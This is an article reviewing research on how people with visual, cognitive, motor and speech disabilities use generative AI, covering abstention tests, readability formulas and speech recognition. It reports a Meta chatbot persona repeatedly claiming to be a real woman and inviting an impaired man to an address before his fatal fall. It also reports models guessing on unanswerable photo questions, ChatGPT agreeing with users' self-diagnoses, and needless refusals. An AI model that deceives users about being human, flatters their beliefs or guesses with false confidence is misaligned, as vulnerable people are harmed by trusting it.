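The models in both studies are more than a year old, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), which is unrelated to blind users, tests AI models on visual tasks chosen to expose their weaknesses. Across three groups of questions, GPT-5 scored between 42% and 71%, and the later GPT-5.5 scored between 56% and 85%. Google's Gemini models also improved. These gains are on questions that have an answer, but blind users also need to know when a photo does not contain the answer.

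### Models that guess, and the price of refusing

*Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models abstain, meaning they reply that they cannot answer. Researchers at the University of Copenhagen and Heriot-Watt University wrote 882 questions about 98 videos that blind and low-vision people had recorded of objects at home. A third of the questions concerned things that the video did not show. When one of these asked what was written on a parcel, a model answered "Amazon", but the correct reply was that there was not enough information.

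The seven models that could process video scored between 56% and 78% on questions about colour, shape and number, but between 8% and 18% on the unanswerable questions. The researchers then told the models to reply "Not enough information" when necessary. All improved, but most still scored no more than 50%. Two improved much more, but also began refusing questions they could have answered.

This study tested only small, openly available models, which are weaker than those in commercial apps. *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) quotes Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers, as saying that the hardest questions get the most confident answers. The test measured whether the models answered, not how confident they sounded.

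*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) found that larger models have the same problem of answering questions that can't be answered from the photo. It used questions about ordinary photos, and half the questions were unanswerable because, for example, the object was too small or partly hidden. When simply asked the question, three commercial models declined only 16.3% of the unanswerable ones. When asked instead to judge whether the question could be answered from the photo, they flagged 94.9% of the unanswerable ones but accepted only 68.4% of the answerable ones, down from 98.0%.

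A small example shows what this would cost a user. It is an illustration, not a result. Suppose a blind person asks 100 questions, and the photo contains the answer to 88 of them, which is about the share in the VisionPal diary. Applying the rates for the commercial models gives:

| Illustration: 100 questions | Model answers directly | Model judges first |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, and it answers | 86 | 60 |
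| Answerable, but it refuses | 2 | 28 |
| Unanswerable, but it guesses | 10 | 1 |
| Unanswerable, and it refuses | 2 | 11 |

Judging first whether a question is answerable prevents nine guesses but loses 26 answers, so it is worthwhile only if a guess does about three times as much harm as a needless refusal. That is probably true for a medicine label but not for the colour of a shirt. If poorer photos made only half the questions answerable, judging first would prevent 39 guesses and lose 15 answers. The example counts every answer to an answerable question as useful, but some would be wrong, and judging first might prevent some of those too.

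*CoMet* (2026) notes that needless refusals may force blind users to retake the photo or ask someone else. It recommends testing with blind and low-vision users to find out when refusing helps and what the app should offer next.

Models could get better at judging when to answer and when to refuse. He and Chen found that signals inside two small models separated answerable from unanswerable questions well, even while the models were answering everything. They think training rewards models for producing an answer. After they trained one of the models to decide whether to answer before writing its reply, it chose correctly between answering and refusing 86% of the time, up from 57%. Their photos were not taken by blind people, and they deliberately kept the harder questions, so the rates may differ in everyday use. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), some models often answered "Unknown" when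 the images were badly degraded, while others rarely did.

Garg and colleagues found many captions that were wrong overall but right in part, and suggest that models should withhold only the uncertain part. For a blurred box, that could mean "chewy chocolate chip granola bars, but I can't read the brand". VisionPal users asked for something similar. One wanted best-effort estimates with caveats, and another wanted the app to say that it was not sure but that something was "probably" the case. Partial answers keep most of the useful information, but they help only if the model is uncertain about the parts it gets wrong.

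### How blind people check an answer

Blind people already had ways of checking AI descriptions before the current models were released. For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people who often used AI tools to get visual information. Participants tested the tools in familiar, low-risk situations to learn where the tools failed. They also used touch and other non-visual skills, compared apps and devices, and chose carefully when to involve sighted people.

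The later tests help explain how well these methods work:

- A second photo can be a real check, because a small change in framing can change the answer, as with the Mucinex box. If both photos are blurred, though, the same error may come back.
- A second tool is weaker evidence than it seems. Three of the four models called the Sprite box Pepsi, so a user who compared two of them could easily have heard the wrong brand twice.
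- Touch can reveal that a "box of cereal" is a can. It cannot distinguish two cans of the same size.
- A sighted person can settle most questions but may not be available, and the user may not want to show them a pregnancy test or a bank letter.

Garg and colleagues cite an experiment in which blind people used an object recogniser on common foods and noticed only about half of its errors, even after repeated attempts. Some respondents to their survey avoided this problem with medicines by using ScripTalk, which reads an electronic tag on the packet instead of a photo.

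Explanations designed for sighted people, such as the common heatmap that colours the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer, are of little help to blind users. Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about whether the tools should give confidence ratings. Some thought a rating would let them discard poor answers quickly, while others did not want more information to listen to. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) describes an earlier system, ImageExplorer, that let blind people explore the layers of an image by touch. Using it made them more sceptical of AI errors than reading captions did.

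### Checking a generated image

A blind person has fewer ways to check an AI-generated picture than a photo of a real product. They can pick up the product, scan its barcode or take a second photo, but generating a picture again produces a different one. The user wants to know whether the picture matches what they had in mind, including details they left out of the request. A sighted helper can describe the picture but has to be told what the user intended.

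Image generators make mistakes often enough to matter. In *Blind-Spots-Bench*, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 scored between 10% and 86%, depending on the group of tasks.

GenAssist, a 2023 research system, was an early attempt to help. It used a language model to turn the user's request into questions about the picture, such as whether the dog was on the left, and a vision-language model to answer them. It also described details the user had not asked for and summarised how several versions of the picture differed, so a blind user could choose between them without listening to a full description of each. The detailed descriptions that Adobe added to Firefly in 2026 serve a similar purpose, but for one image at a time.

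Both approaches use AI to check AI, so if the checking model misses a sixth finger, the description will leave it out. Sharp, well-framed images avoid the flaws that caused so many errors in descriptions of blind people's photos, but the model may still guess, as He and Chen's models did on ordinary photos. A user about to publish the picture may want a sighted person to look at it first.

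## Studies with people who have intellectual, learning or attention disabilities

Blind users of visual description tools usually know what they want to ask and can follow the answer, but their main difficulty is checking it. People with intellectual disabilities, which affect reasoning, learning and everyday skills from childhood, can have trouble at every stage, from deciding what to ask to checking the answer. The evidence comes from observations of a few small groups, measurements of how hard chatbot text is to read, and accounts by autistic people and others of their own use.

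### Sixteen students doing coursework with ChatGPT

*Challenges in accessing generative AI for users with cognitive disabilities* (García-Mata, Francisco Gilmartín and Hervás Ballesteros, 2025) reports observations of 16 students during a course session at the Complutense University of Madrid in November 2024. The students were taking a certificate that trains young people with intellectual disabilities to help evaluate how inclusive an environment is. Yahya Amar, who helped at the session, describes it most fully in the undergraduate thesis *AccIA* (2025).

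Two of the researchers, who also teach on the programme, began with a lesson. They explained what generative AI is, went through the ChatGPT screen and showed examples of its mistakes. They also gave some tips: write a clear question, confirm anything important on a website, in a book or with a teacher, and ask for examples or a simpler version if an answer is complicated. The students then did three tasks with ChatGPT:

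- They found out why the university's coat of arms has a swan on it.
- They learned the difference between spending on needs and spending on wants, and sorted a list of expenses.
- They prepared questions for an interview with a vice-dean.

Five helpers each sat with a small group, answered questions and took notes. The students filled in questionnaires before and after the session. Their tutor described each student's disability and independence beforehand, and the helpers rated how each student had managed.

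Eleven of the 16 students (69%) needed help to phrase a question. Nine (56%) said they understood the answers only occasionally. Three (19%) could check an answer on their own.

HumanAI, the research project behind the session, reports on its website that the students faced another barrier because they could not ask ChatGPT to adapt its answers, for instance by using simpler language, or did not think to. The lesson had covered this, so telling people once that they can ask is probably not enough.

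A scanner would not have found these problems. Yahya Amar ran two scanners on ChatGPT in December 2024, and most of the errors they flagged concerned users with visual disabilities. When she checked the page by hand against W3C's guidance on cognitive accessibility, she found other gaps, including no advice on wording a question, no way to slow the text down and no summary option. Any user can type a request for a summary, but the session suggests that some people will only use the option if they can see it.

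The percentages are rough because there were only 16 students. Even if they had been a random sample, three out of 16 would fit a true share anywhere between about 7% and 43%. They were not a random sample, and people on a university course probably read better and use computers more than most people with intellectual disabilities. Helpers could have pushed the figures either way, since students may have accepted help they didn't need, and the help may have made the answers easier to follow. Some of the raters were also the students' teachers. The study had only one session, so it cannot show how much practice would help.

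The study also had no comparison group, and people without disabilities find prompting hard too. *Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines* (2025) builds on earlier findings that users often struggle to write effective prompts, and classifies the errors in 642 interactions by 107 learners. The Madrid study shows that all three difficulties occur, but not how much greater they are for people with intellectual disabilities than for other people.

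### Children who understood the answers

In *Towards Accessible Information Retrieval for Children With a Mild Intellectual Disability* (Weijers, Ooms and colleagues, 2026), children with a mild intellectual disability did a self-exploration task using either Google search or a chat system built on GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The comparison is useful because a child without a chatbot would probably search the web.

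The children understood GPT-4o's language well but struggled to write their requests. Personalisation and continuity also mattered for keeping them engaged.

Both studies found that writing the request was hard, although one involved young adults doing set coursework and the other children exploring for themselves. That makes it the best-supported finding about this group. They differ on whether users understood the answers, and there are several possible reasons:

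- The Madrid students used the ordinary version of ChatGPT. Weijers and colleagues had already tested how well GPT-4o simplifies text, so their chat system probably wrote more simply.
- Weijers and colleagues report that the children understood the answers linguistically, meaning the words and sentences. The Madrid figure is the students' own report, and a student who knows every word may still not see how an answer helps with a task.
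- Coursework requires students to learn something new and apply it, as with needs and wants, while a child exploring a topic can skip whatever is unclear.

The first explanation is more encouraging, because a company can change how its chatbot writes. If the second is right, simpler wording would solve only part of the problem.

### Help with writing the request

Most proposed remedies let the user choose or complete something instead of starting from an empty prompt box. Yahya Amar's web application OlivIA offers question templates in which the user fills in only the key words. After each answer, buttons offer a summary, an example or a simpler version, so the user does not have to remember that these options exist. A short questionnaire at the start records the user's difficulties and preferences, and OlivIA adjusts its answers to them.

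In *Thinking Outside the [Chat]Box*, Francisco, Guasch and Hervás (2026) gave the same design task to 35 computer science students and 15 industrial design students. One team's "guided mode" asks the user one question at a time and builds the request from the replies. Another design points out what is missing from a request before the user sends it. Two teams' designs break the answer into steps and show the next step only when the user ticks a box to confirm the previous one. Several teams proposed a "reliability traffic light" that marks each answer green, yellow or red.

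People with intellectual disabilities did not take part in the design work, and Francisco and colleagues call the benefits hypothetical until such users have tested the ideas. Some of the ideas have weaknesses. A user can tick a box without understanding the step. The traffic light would require software that detects hallucinations as they happen, which Francisco and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem. The light would also matter most to people like the 13 Madrid students who could not check an answer alone, and they would have little reason to doubt a green light on a wrong answer.

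Another approach is to teach people to write prompts. *Teaching Students with Learning Disabilities to be Prompt Engineers* suggests classroom activities such as drawing, checklists and sentence frames, which are half-written sentences that students complete. In the United States, "learning disabilities" usually means specific difficulties such as dyslexia, but in Britain it means intellectual disability, so readers can easily apply advice written for one group to the other by mistake.

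A template is much like a sentence frame built into the product. People can use it without a lesson, but it suits only the questions its designer expected. This is less of a problem for a tool with a narrow subject, because the designer can list most of the likely questions. UTS's *Supporting students with learning disabilities to navigate university using AI* (2026) describes one such tool, GuideLight Chat, a prototype that a student researcher at the University of Technology Sydney based on the experiences of students with learning disabilities. It covers university information, such as which subjects a student can take and what they must pass first.

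### What a readability formula measures

Researchers often judge how easy a chatbot's answers are to follow by using a formula instead of readers. The most common is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates the US school grade that a reader needs to have reached:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The first part rises with average sentence length and the second with average word length. The table shows the calculation for two 100-word answers.

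| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 4 | 10 |
| Syllables | 170 | 130 |
| Sentence part | 0.39 × 25 = 9.75 | 0.39 × 10 = 3.90 |
| Word part | 11.8 × 1.7 = 20.06 | 11.8 × 1.3 = 15.34 |
| Grade after subtracting 15.59 | 14.2 | 3.7 |

Answer A suits a second-year university student, and answer B suits a child of nine or ten. Splitting answer A into ten sentences without changing any words would lower its score from 14.2 to 8.4.

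A related formula, Flesch Reading Ease, uses the same two averages but gives higher scores to easier text. Answer A scores about 38 on it and answer B about 87.

By these measures, chatbots write at a high reading level unless the user asks for simpler text. For *Evaluation of the artificial intelligence chatbots in frequently asked questions about retinitis pigmentosa*, Biçer and Şahlı (2025) asked ChatGPT-4 and Google's Gemini 30 questions about an inherited eye disease. The default answers averaged grade 11.1 for ChatGPT and 10.3 for Gemini. When asked for sixth-grade versions, both chatbots averaged about 5.9. Biçer and Şahlı, both ophthalmologists, rated the accuracy of every answer out of 5. ChatGPT averaged 4.97 for both versions, while Gemini averaged 4.87 for the default answers and 4.83 for the simplified ones.

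This is some reassurance that simplifying an answer doesn't necessarily make it wrong. However, the study covers only one disease and 30 questions, and Biçer and Şahlı asked each question only once. The paper is also inconsistent about which version of Gemini they tested. ChatGPT's "sixth-grade" answers varied widely around their average, from grade 3 to grade 9.

*Comparison of the readability of ChatGPT and Bard in medical communication* (DeTemple and Meine, 2025) pooled 59 studies of medical text. When the chatbots were not asked to simplify, ChatGPT's answers were about 1.6 grades harder to read than those of Bard or Gemini. When they were asked to simplify a text, ChatGPT's versions were about 1.6 grades easier, but only seven studies tested this and the difference was barely statistically significant. The studies used ChatGPT-3.5 and 4 and their early Google rivals, so the ranking is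 probably a poor guide to current products. DeTemple and Meine also found signs of publication bias, the tendency for studies with striking results to be published more often.

### Why an easy score does not prove understanding

The Flesch-Kincaid formula uses only the numbers of words, sentences and syllables in a text, so shuffling the words within each sentence would make an answer meaningless without changing its score. The formula rates "banana" as harder than "lien", a legal claim on someone's property, because "banana" has more syllables. Splitting a sentence can also remove the word that connects its parts. "You will lose the payment unless you reply by Friday" is clearer than "Reply by Friday. You may lose the payment", although the second version has shorter sentences.

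Different readability formulas also give different results for the same text. Biçer and Şahlı used several and got grade levels from 9.9 to 13.8 for ChatGPT's default answers and from 5.9 to 9.5 for its simplified ones. An answer that meets a sixth-grade target on one formula can therefore miss it by three grades on another.

Readers do not always agree with the scores either. *Children on ChatGPT Readability in an Educational Context* reports feedback on ChatGPT's answers from children aged nine and ten in three fourth-grade classes. ChatGPT could adapt its answers to fourth grade, but the researchers concluded that it still needed to improve to reach the right level. Weijers and colleagues found that GPT-4o beat Meta's Llama 3 on all five automatic measures of simplification, including Flesch-Kincaid, but an AI model acting as judge rated Llama 3 slightly higher. Human judges preferred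 GPT-4o for simplicity, structure and trust, and Llama 3 for friendliness and engagement.

Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, looked for signs of difficulty in more than 84,000 ChatGPT and Gemini conversations about money and health from July to October 2025, which US users had agreed to share. They counted how often users repeated or reworded an earlier request, and how often users indicated that an answer was confusing.

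Reading ease was not significantly linked to repeated requests. Users were slightly more likely to signal confusion after easier text, with the odds rising by very roughly 10% for every ten-point increase in Flesch Reading Ease. Easier wording probably did not cause the confusion. Chatbots may write more simply for people who already seem lost. In the conversations about money, longer answers were associated with less confusion when they were light on content and more confusion when they were dense.

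The user's purpose made a larger difference. In conversations about money, the odds of confusion were about 2.6 times as high when the user was trying to learn something, and about a quarter lower when they wanted a simple fact. The Madrid students' task on needs and wants involved learning, while the swan example was closer to a request for a simple fact.

Wang and colleagues can count only users who say something, so they miss anyone who doesn't understand and gives up silently. The Madrid students mostly did not ask for simpler answers, which suggests the method is likely to miss the people with the greatest difficulty. A better test would ask readers, including people with intellectual disabilities, to explain an answer in their own words or act on it.

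### Dyslexia, attention disorders and autism

Dyslexia affects reading and spelling, not reasoning, so a dyslexic person may know exactly what to ask a chatbot and be able to judge the answer once they have read it. Chatbots usually understand misspelled requests, but their long answers are hard for a dyslexic person to read. Researchers have tended to study dyslexia within broader groups. For example, Pierrès, Darvishy and Christen (2024), in *Exploring the role of generative AI in higher education*, interviewed university students with disabilities about ChatGPT because the debate on AI in teaching had paid little attention to whether it helps or hinders inclusion.

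The term "neurodivergent" describes people whose minds work differently from what society treats as normal, including people with dyslexia, autism or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In *Autoethnographic Insights from Neurodivergent GAI “Power Users”*, Glazko, Cha and colleagues (2025) studied themselves. All eight are neurodivergent and use generative AI heavily. They kept diaries and gave interviews, and an AI tool helped keep their accounts anonymous.

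Participants used the tools to save time and mental energy, to take in and combine information, and to communicate the way other people expected. They also asked a chatbot for help when asking a person would have had negative social consequences. They knew about the risks, such as errors, bad advice, dependence and bias against neurodivergent people, and accepted them partly because of pressure to be as fast and productive as everyone else.

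They stress control as one benefit of a general chatbot, since the user decides what to ask for. They cite a survey of wearable devices for autistic people in which only 10% of the devices met needs that autistic people had expressed. The rest aimed to make users' behaviour look more typical.

All the authors work or study in computing or related fields, and they acknowledge that they represent a very small part of the neurodivergent community. They are also expert at writing prompts. If the gains depend on that skill, people who find prompts hard to write may benefit much less from the same product.

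*I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider group, using posts from Reddit, X and Tumblr that mentioned both ChatGPT and autism. An AI model filtered out irrelevant posts, leaving 3,984. One researcher then sorted the content into themes, keeping only first-person accounts by people who described themselves as autistic.

Many of the posts described using ChatGPT to get started on tasks. Some autistic people find it hard to begin or organise a task even when they want to do it. Users described typing in a jumble of thoughts or a list of chores and getting back a plan. Others turned to ChatGPT when they were overwhelmed, including one at a public swimming pool. They valued being able to ask repeatedly without wearing out friends and family.

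Users also had ChatGPT translate between their own way of communicating and other people's. One wanted to tell a colleague that they had already asked three times and that their users were furious, and ChatGPT turned this into a calm request for the colleague to take the lead. Others pasted in a message they had received and asked what the sender really meant. Like blind users who ask for image descriptions, these users are poorly placed to notice a wrong answer, and ChatGPT's answers are based on only one side of the story.

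The main drawback was the loss of users' own voice. Masking, or suppressing autistic traits to fit in, takes a lot of effort. ChatGPT reduces that effort, but several users felt that it was masking for them. One, who had come to rely on it for every email, called the result "the ultimate masking" because other people were now dealing with an algorithm's words.

Users also disagreed about using ChatGPT to find out whether they are autistic. One had it write a questionnaire based on diagnostic criteria and was left in no doubt that they were. Others warned against this because ChatGPT tends to agree with whatever the user already believes. Ma and colleagues list the user's experience as a benefit and the warnings as a risk, but both concern the same use. Whether it helped depends on whether the answer was right, which can't be determined from the posts.

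Some users stopped using ChatGPT for ethical reasons, such as its environmental impact, and gave up the help along with it.

Ma and colleagues found 239 distinct codes for benefits and 50 for risks, but these counts measure how varied the posts were, not how common each experience is. People who post about ChatGPT are also likely to have strong views on it. The paper suggests "beneficial friction", in which a chatbot sometimes makes users do part of the work so that they don't become dependent. This could remove the main benefit for people who use a chatbot because they cannot get started, so it would need testing with them.

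### A death after messages from a Meta chatbot

Less is known about people who lose cognitive abilities later in life. *Exploring the Role of Generative AI in Dementia Resilience Building Activities* (Kot, Engineer and colleagues, 2026) examines how people with mild cognitive impairment or mild to moderate dementia imagine using generative AI in everyday life. The study is useful for design, but it does not measure how well they can judge a chatbot's answers.

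A case that Reuters investigated in August 2025 shows how serious the harm can be. Thongbue Wongbandue, known as Bue, was 76 and lived in New Jersey. His family described him as being in a diminished state, according to the Reuters report that RNZ (2025) republished. He had suffered a stroke nearly a decade earlier and had recently got lost while walking in his own neighbourhood.

He had been exchanging romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona made by Meta. Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025) reports that the chatbot repeatedly told him it was a real woman, invited him to its apartment and gave him an address. His wife feared he would be robbed and reminded him that he no longer knew anyone in the city, but he brushed off her questions.

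He set out in the dark with a suitcase to catch a train. IBTimes UK's *Who Is 'Big Sis Billie'?* reports that he fell in a car park near a railway station, injured his head and neck, and died three days later. Meta declined to comment on the circumstances. It said only that the persona was not Kendall Jenner, with whom it had created an earlier version, and did not claim to be her.

One case cannot show how often this happens, and the immediate cause of death was a fall. But he made the journey because he believed a false statement that the chatbot had made several times. Readability formulas would rate chat messages like these as very easy to read because they are short and use everyday words. But the formulas don't measure how hard it is to judge whether a message is true, which was his difficulty.

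The case also complicates Weijers and colleagues' conclusion that a chatbot for students with a mild intellectual disability needs personalisation so that the child can form a bond with it. A bond may keep a child learning, but it could also make the chatbot's false statements more persuasive. Tests should therefore check whether children still know that the chatbot is a program, as well as whether they keep using it.

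## Evidence on motor and speech disabilities

For people with limited use of their hands, the main difficulty in using a computer is often the number of separate actions a task takes. A chatbot can replace dozens of actions with one request. The Digital Accessibility Centre's *AI, Accessibility, and Trust*, published in February 2026, describes the experience of Siân, who has cerebral palsy and operates her computer mainly by voice. Making a simple table in Word usually took her around 45 minutes because she had to work through long sequences of menus. With ChatGPT, she gives one spoken instruction. ChatGPT has also helped her write emails to her doctor and told her where each option in an automated phone menu led.

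This is Siân's own account, and nobody timed her. The article also has no information on how often the table comes out right the first time. But she can see the result and ask again, so errors are easier for her to handle than for a blind user who asks about a photo.

The time saved could be larger for people who rely on slow typing because they cannot speak clearly. *It's Complicated* (2026), a paper on communication aids, reports that ordinary speech exceeds 150 words a minute, while some text-based aids produce about 2. At that speed, a 150-word email takes 75 minutes to write, while a 15-word request for an AI tool to write it takes seven and a half. Each ten-word correction adds five minutes, so the user still saves time after several corrections.

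### Ways to reach a chatbot

Keyboard and switch users operate a chatbot as they would any other web page. Eye-gaze users select something by holding their gaze on it (dwelling) while a camera tracks where they look. *Multimodal Appearance-based Gaze-Controlled Virtual Keyboard* (Meena and Salvi, 2025) reports that participants using an on-screen keyboard typed 18.3 letters a minute with a mouse and 12.6, or about two and a half words, with an eye tracker. All 20 participants were able-bodied, so the speeds may not hold for people whose eyes or head move involuntarily.

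Windows 11 has built-in dictation and voice control, according to Illinois DoIT's *Windows Speech Recognition*. Some chatbots also have a voice mode for spoken conversation. According to OpenAI's *Continuous voice interaction with GPT‑Live*, ChatGPT's voice mode can now control the user's computer too, which could extend savings like Siân's to other programs.

People with motor disabilities differ widely in which input methods they can use. In *AdaptType* (2026), people with upper-body motor impairments chose their own way of entering text in virtual reality. One participant with poor finger control selected letters by curling a wrist. Another, who had good finger control but weak larger movements, tapped a finger on the desk or used gaze. A participant with no hand or arm function chose voice and gaze, as did one with some use of the right hand.

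### Controls that get in the way

Some chat pages show the buttons for copying or editing a message only while the mouse pointer is over it. People who use a keyboard or switch instead of a pointer may never find these buttons unless the developer also makes them appear when they receive keyboard focus. People who use voice control can't see the button names they need to say. For people who move the pointer with their eyes, the buttons disappear if the pointer drifts off the message.

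Image editors often ask the user to paint over the part of a picture they want to change. This means holding a button down while moving the pointer steadily, which is hard with a tremor and impossible with a single switch. In Preston and Rezwana's inspection, the drawing buttons of one image tool did not work from the keyboard. Describing the change in words avoids the drawing, but the user then depends on the model to get every detail right. *An Autoethnographic Case Study of Generative Artificial Intelligence's Utility for Accessibility* (2023) describes Ally, a composite of two people, whose motor impairment made sketching slow. She could get pictures of her ideas from the image generator Midjourney, but when she needed an illustration of people with various disabilities, it kept getting their assistive technology wrong, and she ended up with nothing good enough to use. Image generators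 have improved greatly since 2023, but someone who cannot retouch a picture by hand still has to request each fix.

While a chatbot is writing its answer, the growing text can move the buttons around it. Silktide describes switch and voice-control users having to time their input to a moving target. Gaze users have the same problem, because they select a button by keeping their eyes on it, and it may move before the selection is complete. Silktide gives no measurements, but the difficulty follows from how these input methods work. Developers can avoid it by keeping the buttons in one place and letting users turn off automatic scrolling.

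Long conversations can also take more work to navigate. Silktide notes that a reply may leave keyboard focus somewhere unpredictable, so the user has to start again from the top. If each answer has five buttons and a switch user's software highlights one item per second, then after ten answers the user could wait 50 seconds to get past the old buttons.

A user who writes 2 words a minute needs ten minutes to enter a 20-word question, and a page with a time limit may log them out and delete the question before they finish. Silktide points out that developers already know how to preserve a conversation when a page reloads.

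### Measuring speech recognition

Many of the people who would benefit most from speaking to a computer have dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used for speech that can make speech slurred, slow or imprecise. Its causes, which can also limit the use of the hands, include cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease, stroke and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively weakens the muscles.

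Researchers usually measure recognition with the word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Zheng, Phukon and colleagues (2025), in *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*, give a useful example. The speaker said "how do you spell exercise", which is five words:

- One system wrote "how do you feel exercise". It substituted one word, so its error rate is 1/5, or 20%.
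- Another wrote "how to spell exercise". It substituted "to" for "do" and deleted "you", so its error rate is 2/5, or 40%.

The second transcript has twice the error rate of the first, but a chatbot could probably answer it correctly. It scored 90 out of 100 on a separate measure of how well the meaning is preserved, compared with 42 for the first.

The error rate also depends on what counts as a correct transcript. *What Counts as an Error?* (2026) gives two transcripts of a person who stutters, "and I got it" and "and i got i i got it". If the reference is what the speaker meant, the second transcript adds three words to a four-word reference, an error rate of 75%. If the reference is every sound the speaker made, the second transcript is better. For a request to a chatbot, the intended words are usually the right reference.

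### Results on impaired speech

The best speech recognition systems now get about one word in 20 wrong on typical speech. The Decoder's *Open ASR Leaderboard tests more than 60 speech recognition models for accuracy* reports a word error rate of 5.63% for the leading English system on one public ranking.

Alsayegh and Masood (2025), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, tested eight commercial services in September 2025, including models from OpenAI and Google. For mild dysarthria, the leading services had error rates of about 1% to 2%. The lowest error rate was 17.7% for moderate dysarthria and 51.8% for severe dysarthria. At those rates, a ten-word request would have about two wrong words for a speaker with moderate dysarthria and five for a speaker with severe dysarthria.

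The test used only eight speakers, two of them mildly affected, so the averages are rough. Among the four severely affected speakers, the average error rate across the services ranged from 49% to 78%. The recordings have also been public for years, and some of the services may have trained on them.

*When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of 25 systems on 11,218 recordings from the Speech Accessibility Project, which collects speech from people with five conditions. The best system had an overall error rate of 13.4%. That average hides large differences, partly because two-thirds of the recordings came from people with Parkinson's disease. The same system's error rate was 4.4% for speech that clinicians rated in the normal range, 35.7% at the third severity level and 73.6%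 at the fifth, though only ten recordings were at the fifth level.

Moure and colleagues also trained one of the models further on impaired speech and tested it on speakers it had not been trained on. The table shows its word error rates.

| Condition | Speakers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 249 | 7.5% | 3.7% |
| ALS | 70 | 18.3% | 5.9% |
| Down syndrome | 21 | 25.7% | 15.2% |
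| Cerebral palsy | 97 | 34.7% | 18.0% |

Training roughly halved the overall error rate, but about one word in six was still wrong for people with cerebral palsy, about the same rate as for people with ALS before training.

Telling a model about the speaker's condition did not have the same effect. When Moure and colleagues gave ten models the speaker's diagnosis or detailed clinical notes, accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell. In tests on two of the models, a wrong diagnosis worked about as well as the right one. Alsayegh and Masood did reduce GPT-4o's error rate on severe dysarthria from 60.1% to 52.9% with an instruction, but a short request to transcribe the English speech word for word worked about as well as one describing slurred speech, mainly because both kept the model from switching to other languages. A user probably gains little by explaining their disability to a chatbot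 before speaking.

In the Speech Accessibility Project's 2025 competition, the winning team cut the error rate from 17.82% to 8.11%, but about three-quarters of the recorded speech came from people with Parkinson's disease. The 2026 competition is much more varied, with only 13 people with Parkinson's among 193 test speakers. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026) reports an error rate of 11.69% for its competition entry, against 21.53% for the organisers' baseline. Both figures are higher than in 2025, probably because the mix of speakers is harder to recognise.

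Nguyen and colleagues found that training helped the hardest-to-understand speakers most. On sentences not in the training data, the share of wrong characters for these speakers fell from 51.9% to 30.6%. For the easiest-to-understand speakers, it fell from 2.4% to 1.9%. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether people could use a system that still gets three characters in ten wrong.

They also found that, for new speakers, the system got 2.6% of characters wrong on sentences that appeared in the training data and 6.4% wrong on new ones. Fixed commands such as "new chat" could therefore become quite reliable before open-ended requests do. Tests that reuse training sentences can also make a system look better than it would be in a conversation.

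Training on one person's voice is another option. *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (2026) describes a system that brought the error rate below 10% for a person whose speech even other people have to concentrate hard to follow. But the user has to make the recordings, which Alsayegh and Masood consider burdensome and often impractical.

### Voice modes that interrupt

A voice mode can also fail by answering too soon. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) explains that ChatGPT's older Advanced Voice Mode treated silence as the end of the user's turn, so even a brief pause could trigger an interruption. People who stutter or need extra breaths may pause often. In an older Apple survey of people who stutter, 36 of 59 respondents (61%) said voice assistants cut them off before they had finished.

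If the system waits longer to avoid interrupting people, it also replies more slowly. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026) simulated this with Turkish speech, where half of the pauses within a turn lasted no more than about 0.5 seconds. To interrupt at most 10% of these pauses, a system with a fixed wait had to stay silent for 1.38 seconds after every turn. Someone with longer pauses would need a longer wait, which other users would find slow, so no single setting can suit everyone.

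Some newer systems use the words as well as the silence to detect whether a sentence is finished. *TurnBench* (2026) found that systems relying on sound alone were too quick to interrupt, while those using language did better. People with dysarthria may benefit less from this, because the system has to recognise their words first.

OpenAI launched GPT-Live in July 2026 to replace the older approach. The model decides many times a second whether to speak or keep listening, and OpenAI says the model now waits when the user pauses to think. In OpenAI's comparisons, people strongly preferred it to Advanced Voice Mode, including for how it handled interruptions. The announcement reports no tests with disabled speakers.

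The opposite problem is a chatbot that stops talking when the user makes an involuntary sound. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) notes that GPT-Live has no options for adjusting how it handles interruptions. Dictating a message avoids both problems if the user decides when to send it.

### How little research covers motor disability

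Researchers mostly test speech recognisers on commands, sentences read aloud and short answers, and don't measure whether speakers get what they want from a chatbot. There is much less research on other motor barriers in generative AI tools. *Generative AI for Enhancing Accessibility and Inclusion in Higher Education* reviewed work on students with visual, hearing and motor disabilities, and included only five of the 54 articles it considered.

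Studies meant to cover many disabilities can still leave out people with motor disabilities. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (Sesari, Mogos and colleagues, 2026) compared the activity of 199 disabled developers before and after the coding assistant GitHub Copilot became free. The study found these developers by searching profiles for words such as "deaf", "blind", "autism" and "disabled". The search terms included dyspraxia, a coordination disorder, but no other condition that mainly limits use of the hands. Sesari and colleagues suggest that developers with motor impairments may benefit from typing less, but their data cannot test this.

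In a proper test, researchers would recruit people by how they operate a computer, including keyboard, switch, gaze and voice users, and let them use their own equipment. Participants would complete whole tasks, such as correcting an answer, editing part of an image and returning to an unfinished conversation. Researchers would compare the time, number of selections and errors with the participants' usual way of doing the same task. They would also need to follow people for more than one session, because a method that works for ten minutes may be too tiring for a day's work.

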